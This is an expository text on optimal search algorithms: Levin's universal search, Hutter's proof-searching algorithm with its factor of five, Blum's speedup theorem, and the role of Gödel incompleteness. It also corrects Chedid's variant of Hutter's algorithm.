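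Suppose that a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps, including the check. It succeeds in the phase of length 2²⁰, where its allowance is 1,024 steps, and the search has then taken at most 2,097,150 steps. If the program needs 1,025 steps, it succeeds in the next phase instead, and the total is at most 4,194,302. In general, the total is below 4 · 2^(l(p)) · (T(p, x) + V). Chedid, following a proof by Ray Solomonoff, gives a factor of 2 instead of 4, which is correct when the program uses exactly its allowance in the last phase.

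One of Chen and Flum's schedules avoids the exponential factor, but its total time grows with the square of the rival program's time. It works in rounds, as in the proof of Blum's corollary about lists of programs. Each round adds one program and runs every program so far for one step. If program 20 needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in round 1,019, after at most 519,690 steps in all. The schedule 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4, which gives each program a fixed share of the steps, would need more than a billion. For program 20, the fixed-share schedule is better once the program needs more than about two million steps.

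Levin also used the idea to measure how hard a single instance is, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rather than only theorem proving in general. The measure, called Kt, is the smallest possible sum of the length in bits of a program that finds a given solution and the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, including the check. A solution that a 20-bit program finds and checks in 1,024 steps has a Kt of at most 30, and universal search finds it within about 2³⁰ steps. The search tries solutions in order of Kt rather than length, so it can find a long proof before a short one that is harder to find.

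### What the verifier contributes

The proof of Blum's corollary required every program on the list to be correct, and Chen and Flum note that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that invert g. The verifier removes the need for such a list. For any program B, let B* be the program that runs B, checks the answer, and outputs it if it is correct but otherwise runs forever. An algorithm can list all the programs B*, and none of them gives a wrong answer. If B inverts g, then so does B*, and the only extra time it takes is the time to check the answer. In *Consistency and Optimality*, Chen, Flum and Müller run all the programs B* in parallel to obtain a version of Levin's theorem with a polynomial loss in place of the constant factor.

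The guarantee is of little use if checking is slow. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices, where the obvious way to check a proposed product is to multiply the matrices again. If the verifier uses the ordinary method, which takes n³ multiplications, universal search takes at least that long, however fast its best candidate is. Multiplying both sides by a random vector is a faster check that takes only on the order of n² operations, but it has a small chance of error. Hutter's own program avoids checking answers by searching for proofs that programs are correct.

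### Why Blum's theorem still holds

Let f be a function with R-speedup, and suppose we have a verifier that accepts a pair (x, y) exactly when y = f(x). Let V(x) be the time it takes to accept the right answer. Universal search with this verifier is a program U that computes f, because every x has exactly one correct answer and some program on the list finds it. For every program q that computes f there is then a constant c, depending on q, such that

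T(U, x) ≤ c · (T(q, x) + V(x)).

But speedup applies to U as it does to every program for f. So there is a program q for f with R(T(q, x)) ≤ T(U, x) on almost every input. Putting the two inequalities together and solving for V(x) gives

V(x) ≥ R(T(q, x))/c − T(q, x).

If R(m) grows faster than every constant multiple of m and programs read their whole input, the right side eventually exceeds T(q, x) by any given factor. For example, if R(m) = 2ᵐ, c = 2²⁰, and q takes 50 steps on an input that is not an exception, the verifier takes at least 2³⁰ − 50 steps, over a billion, to confirm the answer that q computes in 50.

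A better verifier runs q and compares its output with y. This makes universal search much faster, but by the same argument another program is faster still. For any verifier, some program for f computes the answer in far less time than the verifier takes to check it. Levin's bound is therefore true for Blum's function, but the term V(x) is so large that the bound doesn't make universal search optimal.

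For yes-or-no functions, the same conclusion follows without universal search. We can run the verifier on "yes" and "no" side by side and give whichever answer it accepts, which computes f(x) in about 2V(x) steps. With R(m) = 2ᵐ, some program for f therefore takes only about the logarithm of the verifier's time.

If answers can be checked quickly, no program can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, but there may still be an endless sequence of ever faster programs. Suppose the kth program in such a sequence has 10k bits and needs n^(2+1/k) steps on inputs of length n, including the check. Universal search then takes at most 2^(10k) · n^(2+1/k) steps, for every k. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this bound is 2¹⁰¹⁰ · n² with the first program, 2²⁰⁰ · n² with the tenth, and 2¹⁰¹⁰ · n² again with the hundredth. As n grows, later programs give the best bound, so the exponent for universal search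 approaches 2, and universal search eventually becomes faster than any given program in the sequence.

A sequence in which each program is only twice as fast as the one before behaves differently, because the factor 2^(l(p)) can grow as quickly as the speed. Universal search still matches each program up to a constant, but there may be no single constant that works for all of them. A program that beats universal search by a factor of 2^k, even on one input, must have at least k bits, since otherwise 2^(l(p)) would be too small to make up the difference, so a thousandfold advantage requires at least 10 bits.

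The alphabet trick for Turing machines produces sequences of this kind, and Levin counts it among the fake speedups that a careful definition of time should exclude. He also warns against leaving the final check out of the time. If checking the relation between x and y can itself be sped up by more than a constant factor, omitting the check makes that speedup look like a faster search.

### Inputs without a solution and answers without a certificate

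Universal search never stops on an input that has no solution, since no candidate ever passes the check. If some program can try every possibility, we can run it alongside the search and stop when it has ruled them all out. For an unsatisfiable formula, this means going through every assignment, and Levin's theorem does not make that any faster. Trakhtenbrot credits Hartmanis with asking whether some algorithm is optimal both on inputs that have a solution and on inputs that don't, a question that was open in 1984. Whether some program is optimal for recognising tautologies is the question about proof systems from the previous section.

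Even satisfiability is a different problem when the answer is only yes or no, because another algorithm may be able to answer "yes" without finding a satisfying assignment. For a number N of several hundred digits, we can write a formula whose variables encode the prime factors of N and short proofs that they are prime. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so the formula is satisfiable. A program that recognises formulas of this form can answer "yes" immediately, while universal search has to find the factors.

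Chen and Flum turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose some problem is in both NP and coNP, so that its "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates, but is not in P. For any instance, the formula "there is a certificate for yes or a certificate for no" is always satisfiable, and an assignment that satisfies it reveals the answer. If universal search were at most polynomially slower than every program that only recognises satisfiable formulas, it would find these assignments, and so solve the problem, in polynomial time. Hence, if such a problem exists, universal search is not optimal for recognising satisfiable formulas.

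These rivals have an advantage only on special formulas. Let B be any program that decides whether formulas are satisfiable. We can use B to find an assignment by fixing the variables one at a time. For the formula "(p or q) and not p", running B shows that the formula becomes unsatisfiable if p is true and stays satisfiable if p is false, so we make p false and go on to q. With 100 variables this takes at most 200 runs of B, all on formulas no longer than the original. Oleg Verbitsky concluded that the time universal search takes on a satisfiable formula is at most a polynomial in the formula's length and the longest time B takes on any satisfiable formula up to that length. So in the worst case for each length, finding an assignment is not much harder than determining that one exists.

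The constant-factor guarantee also depends on the machine. The bound above counts only the steps of the programs and the verifier, and leaves out the work of simulating and scheduling them. Levin stated his theorem for Kolmogorov–Uspenskii algorithms, which keep their data in a network of linked nodes much as a pointer machine does. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* describes the search using Kt and restates the theorem for storage modification machines, another model of this type. On such machines the extra work adds only a constant factor. A Turing machine with two tapes can simulate rivals that have more, but the standard method turns t steps into about t log t, and with only one tape t steps can become as many as about t². Universal search is therefore not automatically optimal up to a constant factor on Turing machines. The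 difference doesn't matter when the question is only whether the time is polynomial.

### Search problems in NP

In an NP search problem, the task is to find the certificate itself. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, states Levin's theorem for formulas in which each clause has three variables or their negations: for every program A there is a constant c such that, whenever A finds a satisfying assignment in t steps, universal search finds one in at most c · t steps plus a polynomial in the length of the formula. So if any program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, universal search does too.

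It follows that P = NP exactly when universal search takes polynomial time on satisfiable formulas, a result that Chen and Flum credit to Yuri Gurevich. If P = NP, some program decides satisfiability in polynomial time. We can use it to find satisfying assignments by fixing the variables one at a time, and universal search is at most polynomially slower than this method. Conversely, if universal search needs at most n^k steps on satisfiable formulas of length n, we can decide satisfiability by running it for n^k steps and answering "unsatisfiable" if it hasn't finished. So if a polynomial-time algorithm for finding satisfying assignments exists, we can already write one down, and a proof that P = NP would show that it runs in polynomial time.

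The algorithm is useful in practice only if the constant is small. Trevisan considers a rival program only 10 bytes long, for which the factor is 2⁸⁰. If that program solves an instance in a thousandth of a second, universal search is guaranteed only to finish within about 38 trillion years. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) cites the same bound when it correctly says that a universal solver needs "only a constant factor longer" than a specialised one, but that constant is enormous for any realistic program.

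Trevisan proved that no schedule can make the slowdown polynomial in the length of the rival program unless P = NP. For each satisfiable formula, there is a program with a satisfying assignment for it built in. The program prints the assignment if its input is that formula and searches exhaustively otherwise. Its text is only slightly longer than the formula, and it takes linear time on that formula. If the slowdown were polynomial in the length of the text, universal search would find the assignment in polynomial time. Since every satisfiable formula has such a program, P would equal NP.

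Because the actual factor is 2^(l(p)), programs with built-in answers do not give universal search an unfair advantage. For a formula with 100 variables, a program that prints the right assignment may need slightly more than 100 bits, so the factor is at least 2¹⁰⁰, the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, the guarantee therefore matches that of trying every assignment, up to a constant factor.

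Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they can prove theorems, which suggests to him that they contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Such a method would need a programming language that wastes almost no bits, since each wasted bit doubles the search time. Levin admits that this is only a feeling, and people also bring much prior knowledge to a new problem. The idea leads him to ask whether there is a program for colouring graphs with three colours that no rival beats by a factor of 10 on any infinite set of graphs. The factor of 10 would have to hold against every rival, whereas the constant in universal search depends on the rival.

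In 1985, Solomonoff proposed reducing the factor by reusing earlier solutions, as Chedid recounts. If a new solution combines three old ones of 500 bits each, writing it out in full takes 1,500 bits. With a library of 1,024 stored solutions, a reference to one takes 10 bits, so the new program shrinks to about 30 bits and the factor falls from 2¹⁵⁰⁰ to roughly a billion. The saving depends on the library containing the right parts, and a problem that needs a new 500-bit idea still has a factor of at least 2⁵⁰⁰.

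## Hutter's algorithm: within a factor of five of every program with a proof

Universal search needs a verifier, and its slowdown factor doubles with every extra bit in the program it is compared with. Hutter's program M avoids both problems by searching for proofs. Once M finds a proof that a program always gives the right output, it can use that program without checking the answers. However, the guarantee covers only programs that come with a proof, and finding the proof can take an astronomically long time, although that time doesn't depend on the input.

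### What the theorem guarantees

M starts from a program p₀ that computes the function we want, however slowly, and a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can list and check. p₀ can also be a specification instead of a program, such as "the smallest prime factor of x", as long as S can express it. A rival is a program p together with a time bound t_p, a second program that computes a number t_p(x) from the input x. The rival qualifies if S proves that, on every input x, p gives the same output as p₀ and takes at most t_p(x) steps.

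Theorem 1 in Hutter's 2002 paper states that for every such rival and every input x,

T(M, x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · T(t_p, x) + c_p.

Here T(t_p, x) is the time it takes to compute the bound. The numbers c_p and d_p depend on the rival and its proof but not on x, and the factor 5 is the same for all rivals. Nobody has to know the rival or the proof in advance, and there are no exceptional inputs.

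Suppose S proves that some program solves the problem within n² steps on inputs of length n. Computing n² takes about (log n)² steps, so M needs at most 5n² + d(log n)² + c steps for some constants c and d. If someone later finds a program with a proven bound of n^1.5, M already runs within 5n^1.5 steps plus the smaller terms for that program.

### Three processes

M runs three processes side by side.

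- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all proofs in S and reads the last line of each. If that line says that some program p is equivalent to p₀ and runs within some bound t, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It computes t(x) for all pairs on the list in parallel, giving each pair a share 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of its time, where l is the length in bits. Whenever a bound turns out lower than all earlier ones, B records the program as the current best.
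- Process C gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the current best program on x for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program is then the best. If the program halts before the limit, M prints its output and stops. Until B has recorded a program, C runs p₀.

Suppose C has just run p₀ for 64 steps without success when B finds a program with a bound of 300. C runs this program for 128 and then 256 steps, and it doesn't finish. Meanwhile B finds another program with a bound of 100. C starts it with a limit of 512, and it halts after at most 100 steps. C has then taken at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 + 100 = 611 steps, and M as a whole about 764. (In reality, the first useful proof would take far longer to turn up.)

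Only process B divides its time among many candidates as universal search does, and it uses that time to compute bounds rather than to run the programs. The exponential factor therefore applies to T(t_p, x), which is often tiny, rather than to the running time of p.

### Where the factor 5 comes from

Once B has computed t_p(x), the lowest recorded bound is at most t_p(x). C succeeds no later than its first run with a limit k above that bound. The previous limit, k/2, did not exceed the bound, so k/2 is at most t_p(x). All of C's runs take fewer than 2k steps in total, and 2k is at most 4 · t_p(x). Since C gets 80 per cent of the time, M takes at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

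The worst case occurs when t_p(x) is a power of two, such as 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The program must halt in fewer steps than the limit, so a limit of 2²⁰ is just too low, and C needs a run with limit 2²¹. The limits then add up to 4,194,303 steps, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 5,242,879, almost exactly five times the bound.

The calculation is different if C is still busy with a slower program when B finishes computing t_p(x). Let T_B be the time at which B finishes, and k₀ the limit of C's current run. By then C has taken about 0.8 · T_B steps, so k₀ is no more than that. If the next limit, 2k₀, is high enough, C finishes after fewer than 4k₀ steps in all, and M takes at most 4 · T_B. If not, C continues doubling and the first calculation applies. In every case

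T(M, x) ≤ 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(x).

The factor of 5 can be reduced. The calculation counts the last run at its full limit, although the program halts within t_p(x) steps. Counting only the steps it takes gives less than 3 · t_p(x) for C and reduces the factor for M from 5 to 3.75. In the 2002 paper, Hutter reduced the 5 to any number above 4 by giving C a larger share, and wrote that he couldn't reduce it further. He soon reduced it to 1 + ε, for any ε > 0. Schmidhuber reports this factor in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* as a personal communication from Hutter in 2002, and Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) also gives it.

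One way to achieve this is to let C continue its current program without restarting, and switch only if a new program's bound is lower than the number of steps the old program may still need. Each switch then makes C's latest possible finishing time earlier. After B has computed t_p(x), C therefore needs at most t_p(x) more steps. If C gets 80 per cent of the time, the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and with 99 per cent it is about 1.01. The other two processes become slower as their shares shrink, so c_p and d_p grow.

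### The constants

T_B consists of the time A needs to find the proof and the time B needs to compute the bound. Let l be the length in bits of the shortest proof for the rival. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of at most this length. Checking one takes on the order of l² steps, since it has at most l lines, and for each line A has to look through the axioms and the earlier lines to see whether the line follows. Because A gets a tenth of the time, the search takes at most 10 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²) steps, where O(l²) stands for l² times some fixed factor. B then needs at most 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · T(t_p, x). Multiplying both by the 4 in front of T_B gives

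c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²) and d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)).

A 1,000-bit proof is only as long as 125 characters of ordinary text, but even if the hidden factor is 1, it makes c_p about 10³⁰⁹ steps. With a time bound of n³, the term 5n³ overtakes c_p only when n is about 6 × 10¹⁰². Each further bit of proof doubles c_p. The proof is always longer than p and t_p together because its last line contains both.

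For this reason, Schmidhuber regards both universal search and Hutter's program as academic exercises, and he quotes Levin's remark that "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The constant for a 1,000-bit proof is larger than 2^1000.

Hutter proposes several ways to reduce M's overhead. Process A doesn't depend on x, so M can save A's progress and continue from there on the next input, which means that many runs of M share a single search. A good theorem prover could also replace the blind listing of proofs. More speculatively, Hutter suggests that transparent or holographic proofs, a format that allows very fast checking, might reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. Faster checking alone can't do this, because d_p doesn't involve checking proofs and c_p depends mostly on the number of proofs to go through. For a 1,000-bit proof, the l² steps of checking contribute only a factor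 of a million to c_p. If checking took a single step, c_p would still be about 10³⁰³ steps.

### Time bounds that take long to compute

People often quote the factor 5 without the middle term of the theorem, which is d_p times the time needed to compute t_p(x). Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003), for example, describes M as having a factor of 5 and a large additive constant. That is accurate only if the middle term eventually becomes negligible compared with t_p(x).

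For some programs S can prove correctness, but nobody knows a bound that is both good and easy to compute. Hutter's example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. One bound is always available, namely the program's own running time. To compute it, B runs p and counts the steps, so T(t_p, x) is about T(p, x), and the theorem gives

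T(M, x) ≤ (5 + d_p) · T(p, x) + c_p.

The factor is now 5 + d_p. The program that counts the steps of p contains the text of p, so l(t_p) is at least l(p). If p has 100 bits, d_p is at least 40 · 2²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹. For the same program, universal search has a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Chedid gives Hutter's factor as 5 + 40 · 2^l(p), which would require a code that lets the bound refer to p without repeating it. Even with such a code, the factor for this program is about 5 × 10³¹.

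M chooses programs by their proven bounds, not their actual speed, so a loose bound that is easy to compute doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one program takes n² steps but has a proven bound of n³, while another takes n^2.5 steps and has a proof of that bound. C runs the second program until B has counted the steps of the first, and B devotes only a tiny share of its time to that count.

Since the theorem holds for every bound that S can prove, M's running time is limited by whichever bound gives the lowest total. For example, a 100-bit program might have a proven bound of 2^n but need only n² steps on most inputs. If we leave out the constant c_p, using 2^n as the bound limits M to about 5 · 2^n steps, while using the program's own running time limits it to about 6 × 10⁶¹ · n². On those inputs, the second limit is lower from n = 219 onwards.

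Computational Complexity also points out that a good factoring method may have no proof of correctness or of its running time. M would ignore such a method, while universal search would run it and check its answers. M's factor of 5 does not cover these methods, but M can still benefit from them indirectly. Suppose the task is to list the prime factors of x in increasing order, so that every input has exactly one right answer. S can prove that universal search performs this task, because it checks every answer before printing it and one of the programs it runs is trial division. Universal search, with its own running time as the bound, is therefore one of M's rivals. So M is slower than universal search by at most a constant factor and an additive constant, neither of which depends on which unproven method universal search uses.

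### One program that is nearly shortest and nearly fastest

The faster programs in Blum's theorem get longer and longer, since there are only finitely many programs of any given length. Hutter shows that programs with proofs don't force this choice between short and fast. Let K″ be the length of the shortest program that S proves equivalent to p₀. Theorem 2 states that there is a single program p̃, equivalent to p₀, with two properties:

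1. The length of p̃ is at most K″ plus a constant that doesn't depend on p₀.
2. The running time of p̃ satisfies the bound of Theorem 1 for every rival, with slightly different c_p and d_p.

The proof replaces M's starting program, p₀, with the shortest program that S proves equivalent to it. The resulting algorithm is longer than this shortest program only by the fixed length of the instructions for the three processes. S can still prove each rival equivalent to the new starting program, because it proves both equivalent to p₀. The proofs become somewhat longer, which changes the constants.

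Suppose p₀ has 300 characters, the shortest provably equivalent program has 120, and the machinery of M takes 5,000. Then p̃ has 5,120 characters, far more than p₀. Calling p̃ "nearly shortest" is therefore meaningful only for functions whose shortest programs are long compared with M. Hutter concludes that longer programs save at most a finite number of steps and can't improve the rate at which the time grows. That number can be as large as c_p, so a longer program may well be worth having in practice.

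An algorithm can approach K″ from above by listing proofs and keeping the shortest program found so far, although it cannot determine when it has reached K″. Hutter restricts the definition to provable equivalence because no algorithm even converges to the length of the shortest program equivalent to p₀, whether or not the equivalence can be proved.

### Why S cannot prove that M is correct

M could print a wrong answer if S proved a false equivalence. If p₀ halts on every input and S can verify finite calculations, S only has to be consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, to rule this out. Suppose M ran a program that printed 7 on some input where p₀ prints 8. Both runs are finite calculations, so S can prove that the two programs differ on this input. But M would have run the program only because S had proved that they never differ, so S would contradict itself. The same argument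 applies to the time bounds, since S can also verify that a program has not halted after a given number of steps.

This makes M's correctness depend on S's consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that S therefore cannot prove that M is equivalent to p₀.

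To see why, suppose that S contained a contradiction. It would then prove every statement, and process A would eventually list every program with every time bound, including zero. From then on, C would run the first program listed with bound zero. That program would be unrelated to p₀, and on inputs that take long enough, M would print that program's output or never stop. So if M is always correct, S must be consistent. S can prove this implication. If it could also prove that M is always correct, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

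The argument requires a task that takes longer and longer on larger inputs and that p₀, the arbitrarily chosen program, doesn't happen to perform. If p₀ performed the task in three steps on every input, C would run it with limits of 1, 2 and 4 and print its output before A had checked a single proof, and S could easily prove M correct. For most tasks of interest, however, proving M correct requires an assumption from outside S, and a stronger system that adds the consistency of S as an axiom can prove it.

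Hutter at first overlooked this point. The first version of his paper, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter 2000), described the program p̃ of Theorem 2 as provably equivalent to p₀. The 2002 version drops the word "provably" and adds van Emde Boas's remark, but its abstract still places the most efficient program "among the shortest programs provably computing" the function. Taken literally, this is wrong for p̃, because S proves the equivalence for the shortest program inside p̃ but not for p̃ itself.

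Chen and Flum worked out the same connection for programs built by Levin's method. Given a theory T and a set of strings, they construct a program that should accept exactly the members of the set. T proves that the program's correctness is equivalent to T's own consistency. They then argue in the opposite direction from van Emde Boas. They take a set of Stockmeyer's that can be decided in exponential time but has no optimal accepting program, and show that T can't prove their program correct for it. T therefore can't prove its own consistency, so Gödel's theorem follows from a result about the absence of optimal programs.

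### What M assumes about the machine

The factor of 5 holds only if the machine on which Hutter runs every program, including M, can simulate its own programs at full speed, stop them at a given limit, and switch between the three processes without losing time. If each simulated step took three real ones, the factor would become 15. With the standard simulation on a two-tape Turing machine, M would no longer stay within any constant factor, and the same is true of universal search.

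The three processes do not have to run in parallel. M can run them one after another for a limited time and then start again with twice the time. Hutter calculates that this makes A and B at most four times slower and doesn't affect C. He expects the theorem to hold for pointer machines and Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machines as well.

### Chedid's variant

Chedid's 2017 paper contains a simpler version of Hutter's program that is supposed to have no additive constant. Like Chedid's version of universal search, it runs in phases whose length t doubles each time, and each phase has three steps.

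1. For every proof f of at most log₂ t bits, write down its first t · 2^(−l(f)) characters.
2. If these end with a statement that some p is equivalent to p₀ and runs within t_p, compute t_p(x) for at most t · 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) steps. Keep the program with the lowest bound so far.
3. Run that program on x for at most t steps. If it halts, print the output and stop.

According to Chedid, the total time is at most a constant times l² · t_p(x), where l is the length of the proof for the program that finally succeeds. For a 1,000-bit proof, this bound would replace Hutter's factor of 5 with about a million but remove the 10³⁰⁹ steps of c_p.

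The bound doesn't follow, because Chedid's derivation assumes that the last phase is no longer than t_p(x). Writing down a whole proof of l bits requires a phase of length t with t · 2^(−l) ≥ l, so t must be at least l · 2^l. For l = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰⁴, no matter how fast the program described by the proof is. If that program needs 1,000 steps, Chedid's formula gives about a billion steps (taking the hidden constant as 1), but his algorithm can't reach the proof in that time. The derivation also leaves out that computing the time bound requires a phase of at least 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · T(t_p, x) steps. Unlike M, the variant doesn't run p₀ at the start, so it makes no progress on any input until it has found a proof.

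A second error affects large inputs. Each phase of length t goes through all proofs of up to log₂ t bits, but Chedid counts the steps to check each one as if it were as long as the successful proof. In a phase of length 2^10,000, most proofs have close to 10,000 bits. By Chedid's estimate of l² steps to check a proof of l bits, each takes about 100 million steps, not the million he counts when the successful proof has 1,000 bits. The number of steps per proof grows with t, so the derivation doesn't establish any constant factor.

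Chedid makes a similar claim for programs without an easily computable time bound. For these he accepts a factor of 2^l(p) but again finds no large additive term, because he assumes that the last phase takes exactly 2^l(p) times as long as p. This assumption also ignores the time needed to reach the proof.

We can repair the variant by giving each proof t · 2^(−l(f)) steps for writing and checking together, using a code in which no proof is the beginning of another, and computing each bound only once per phase. By Kraft's inequality, the proofs then take at most t steps per phase, and so do the bounds. The run of the best program takes at most another t, so a phase costs at most 3t and all phases up to the last, of length T, cost less than 6T. The program finishes in the first phase that is long enough to check the proof, compute the bound and run a program within t_p(x) steps. That phase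 is less than twice as long as the most demanding of the three tasks requires. Apart from the overhead of organising the work, the total is therefore less than

12 · t_p(x) + 12 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · T(t_p, x) + 12 · 2^l · O(l²).

The repaired program is simpler than M and runs everything in sequence. But its bound has the same three terms as Hutter's, with a factor of 12 instead of 5, and the additive constant is still exponential in the length of the proof.

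## Running Hutter's algorithm on a function that has no fastest program

Let f be one of Blum's functions, built for the overhead R(t) = 2^t. For every program that computes f, another computes it in at most the base-2 logarithm of the first program's time on almost every input. When Hutter's program M is given a program p₀ for f, M also computes f, so some program q for f is exponentially faster than M. But M's running time is within a constant factor of that of every program that S proves equivalent to p₀, so S has no proof that q computes f.

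### Why S has no proof for the faster program

The derivation assumes that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves about programs is true. Otherwise M might run a wrong program and print wrong answers, and Blum's theorem applies only to programs that compute f. (If p₀ halts on every input, consistency is enough here, as the previous section explained.)

1. Since S is sound, M computes f. By Blum's theorem, some program q for f satisfies 2^T(q, x) ≤ T(M, x) for almost every x.
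2. Suppose S proves that q is equivalent to p₀. S also proves that q never exceeds its own running time, so q with that bound is one of M's rivals. Therefore T(M, x) ≤ (5 + d) · T(q, x) + c for every x, where d and c depend on q but not on x.
3. Together these give 2^T(q, x) ≤ (5 + d) · T(q, x) + c for almost every x. The left side grows exponentially with T(q, x) and the right side only linearly, so there must be a number B that T(q, x) exceeds on at most finitely many inputs.
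4. No program for f has such a bound. Each speedup saves at least one step on almost every input, because 2^m is greater than m. After B + 1 speedups in a row, a program would take fewer than zero steps on almost every input.

So S does not prove that q is equivalent to p₀, however large the constants are. If 5 + d were 2^100,000 and c were 2^300,000, the inequality in step 3 would still fail wherever q takes more than 300,000 steps.

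The same q also beats every program that S proves correct. If p is such a program, M's running time is within a constant factor of p's, so 2^T(q, x) is at most a constant times T(p, x), plus another constant. This is an instance of Blum's corollary about lists, because the programs with proofs form a list of correct programs and M plays the role of the program that runs the whole list in parallel.

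Chen and colleagues state a result of this kind for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for almost all of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, then, ignoring polynomial differences in speed, there is a yes-or-no problem that has no optimal program but has a program at least as fast as every program that ZFC proves correct. A program can solve this problem, which comes from Messner, in exponential time, so the conflict between speed and proof also arises for functions easier than Blum's.

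### The missing fact

Let p₀ be the direct program for g_0, the function from Blum's construction, and let i be M's number in the list of programs. The faster program q skips programs 0 to i and has a table of corrections for the inputs where the construction cancels one of them. If the construction cancels program j, S can prove this by carrying out the finite calculation. If it never cancels j, then S needs to prove that

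T(j, y) > h(j+1, y) for every y > j,

which says that program j exceeds its budget on every input above j. If S could prove this for every program up to i that is never cancelled, S could also prove that q's table is complete, and hence that q is correct. So for at least one of these programs the statement is true, but S cannot prove it.

This happens for a program c that ignores its input and searches the proofs of S for a contradiction. If S is consistent, c runs forever and the construction never cancels it. If S were inconsistent, c would find a contradiction after some fixed number of steps, and the construction would eventually cancel c because c's budget grows without limit. S can prove all this, so a proof in S that c is never cancelled would yield a proof in S that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The direct program for g_0 must run c for its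 full budget on every input above c, always without result. A faster program leaves c out and is still correct because S is consistent.

Every computable function has correct programs that S cannot prove correct, so the lack of such a proof does not by itself cause speedup. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) shows how to turn a program p, such as a sorting program, into a program p′ that S cannot prove equivalent to it. On input x, p′ searches for x steps for a proof in S that p′ is equivalent to p. If it finds one, it outputs one more than p's output. Otherwise, it outputs the same as p. If such a proof existed, p′ would differ from p on all large inputs, and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and p′ always gives the same output as p. It is longer and slower than p only by small constant factors.

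This does not hurt M's performance, because p is about as fast as p′ and may well have a proof. Chen and colleagues made this observation into an exact criterion, again ignoring polynomial differences. A yes-or-no problem has an optimal program if and only if some sound formal system can prove, for every program that solves the problem, that some program as fast as it is correct. If an optimal program exists, a single axiom stating that it is correct is enough. If none exists, then for every sound system there is a program that solves the problem such that no program the system proves correct is as fast.

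A fast check can replace the proof. Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, asked whether matrix multiplication might have an endless sequence of better and better algorithms without provable guarantees, and ruled this out for programs that may use random numbers. Universal search can use the fast check with random vectors, repeating it more often for programs further down the list to keep the total probability of error small. Every rival needs about n² steps to write down the product, so a check that takes about n² steps increases the running time by at most a constant factor. The search is therefore optimal, with a small chance of error, up to a constant factor that depends on the rival, whether or not the rival has a proof.

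### Adding the missing axioms

Let S₁ be S with the missing statements about programs 0 to i added as axioms. They are true, so S₁ is sound, and S₁ proves q correct. Let M₁ be Hutter's program built on S₁ instead of S. Then for almost every x,

T(M₁, x) ≤ (5 + d) · T(q, x) + c ≤ (5 + d) · log₂ T(M, x) + c.

With 5 + d = 2^100,000 and c = 2^300,000 as before, if M takes 2^(2^400,000) steps on an input, M₁ takes at most about 2^500,000 steps on it, unless the input is an exception.

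But M₁ also computes f, so some program q₁ is exponentially faster than M₁, and S₁ cannot prove q₁ correct. Adding the missing facts to S₁ gives a system S₂ and a program M₂ that is exponentially faster than M₁. The process can be repeated forever.

An obvious axiom to add is that S is consistent, which settles the case of the program c and lets the stronger system prove M correct. Chen and colleagues show that no weaker axiom is enough for a program like M. Their result covers any problem that no program solves in polynomial time. If an extension of S proves that some program solves the problem and is as fast as every program S proves correct, the extension also proves that S is consistent. The consistency of S is therefore the right axiom for certifying M, but it may not be enough for beating M, because the faster program q skips every program up to M's own number, and some of these may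 need other axioms.

No algorithm can list all the axioms needed. Suppose an algorithm lists true axioms forever, choosing them by any method. S together with the whole infinite list is still a sound formal system, because the axioms are true and a program can list and check the proofs. This system therefore has its own version of M, and some program for f is exponentially faster than that version. In particular, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that are never cancelled. If one could, the system with all those facts as axioms would prove correct the program that beats its own version of M, which is a contradiction.

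A wrong guess about which programs are never cancelled can make the proof system inconsistent. In the toy example with five programs, program 2 exceeds its budget on inputs 3 and 4, so someone might add an axiom that the construction never cancels it. But program 2 finishes within its budget on input 5. The new system can verify this by calculation, which contradicts the axiom, so it proves every program equivalent to p₀, and M₁ may then print anything. A wrong guess in the table of a faster program is much less harmful because it can cause only finitely many wrong answers.

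### Does a fastest program with a proof in ZFC have to exist?

There is a tempting argument that f, although it has no fastest program, must still have a fastest one among those that ZFC proves correct. In this argument, the list contains a first program that the construction never cancels but that ZFC cannot prove is never cancelled. A provably correct program for f could skip the programs before that one but would have to keep running it, so it couldn't get any faster.

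The last step does not hold in general. Let c′ be a program that, on input y, checks only the proofs in ZFC of at most log₂ y bits, stops if one of them leads to a contradiction, and otherwise runs forever. ZFC cannot prove that c′ is never cancelled, for the same reason as with c. But a program for f can check the same proofs, of which there are fewer than 2y, instead of running c′ for its enormous budget, and ZFC can prove that this shortcut is correct.

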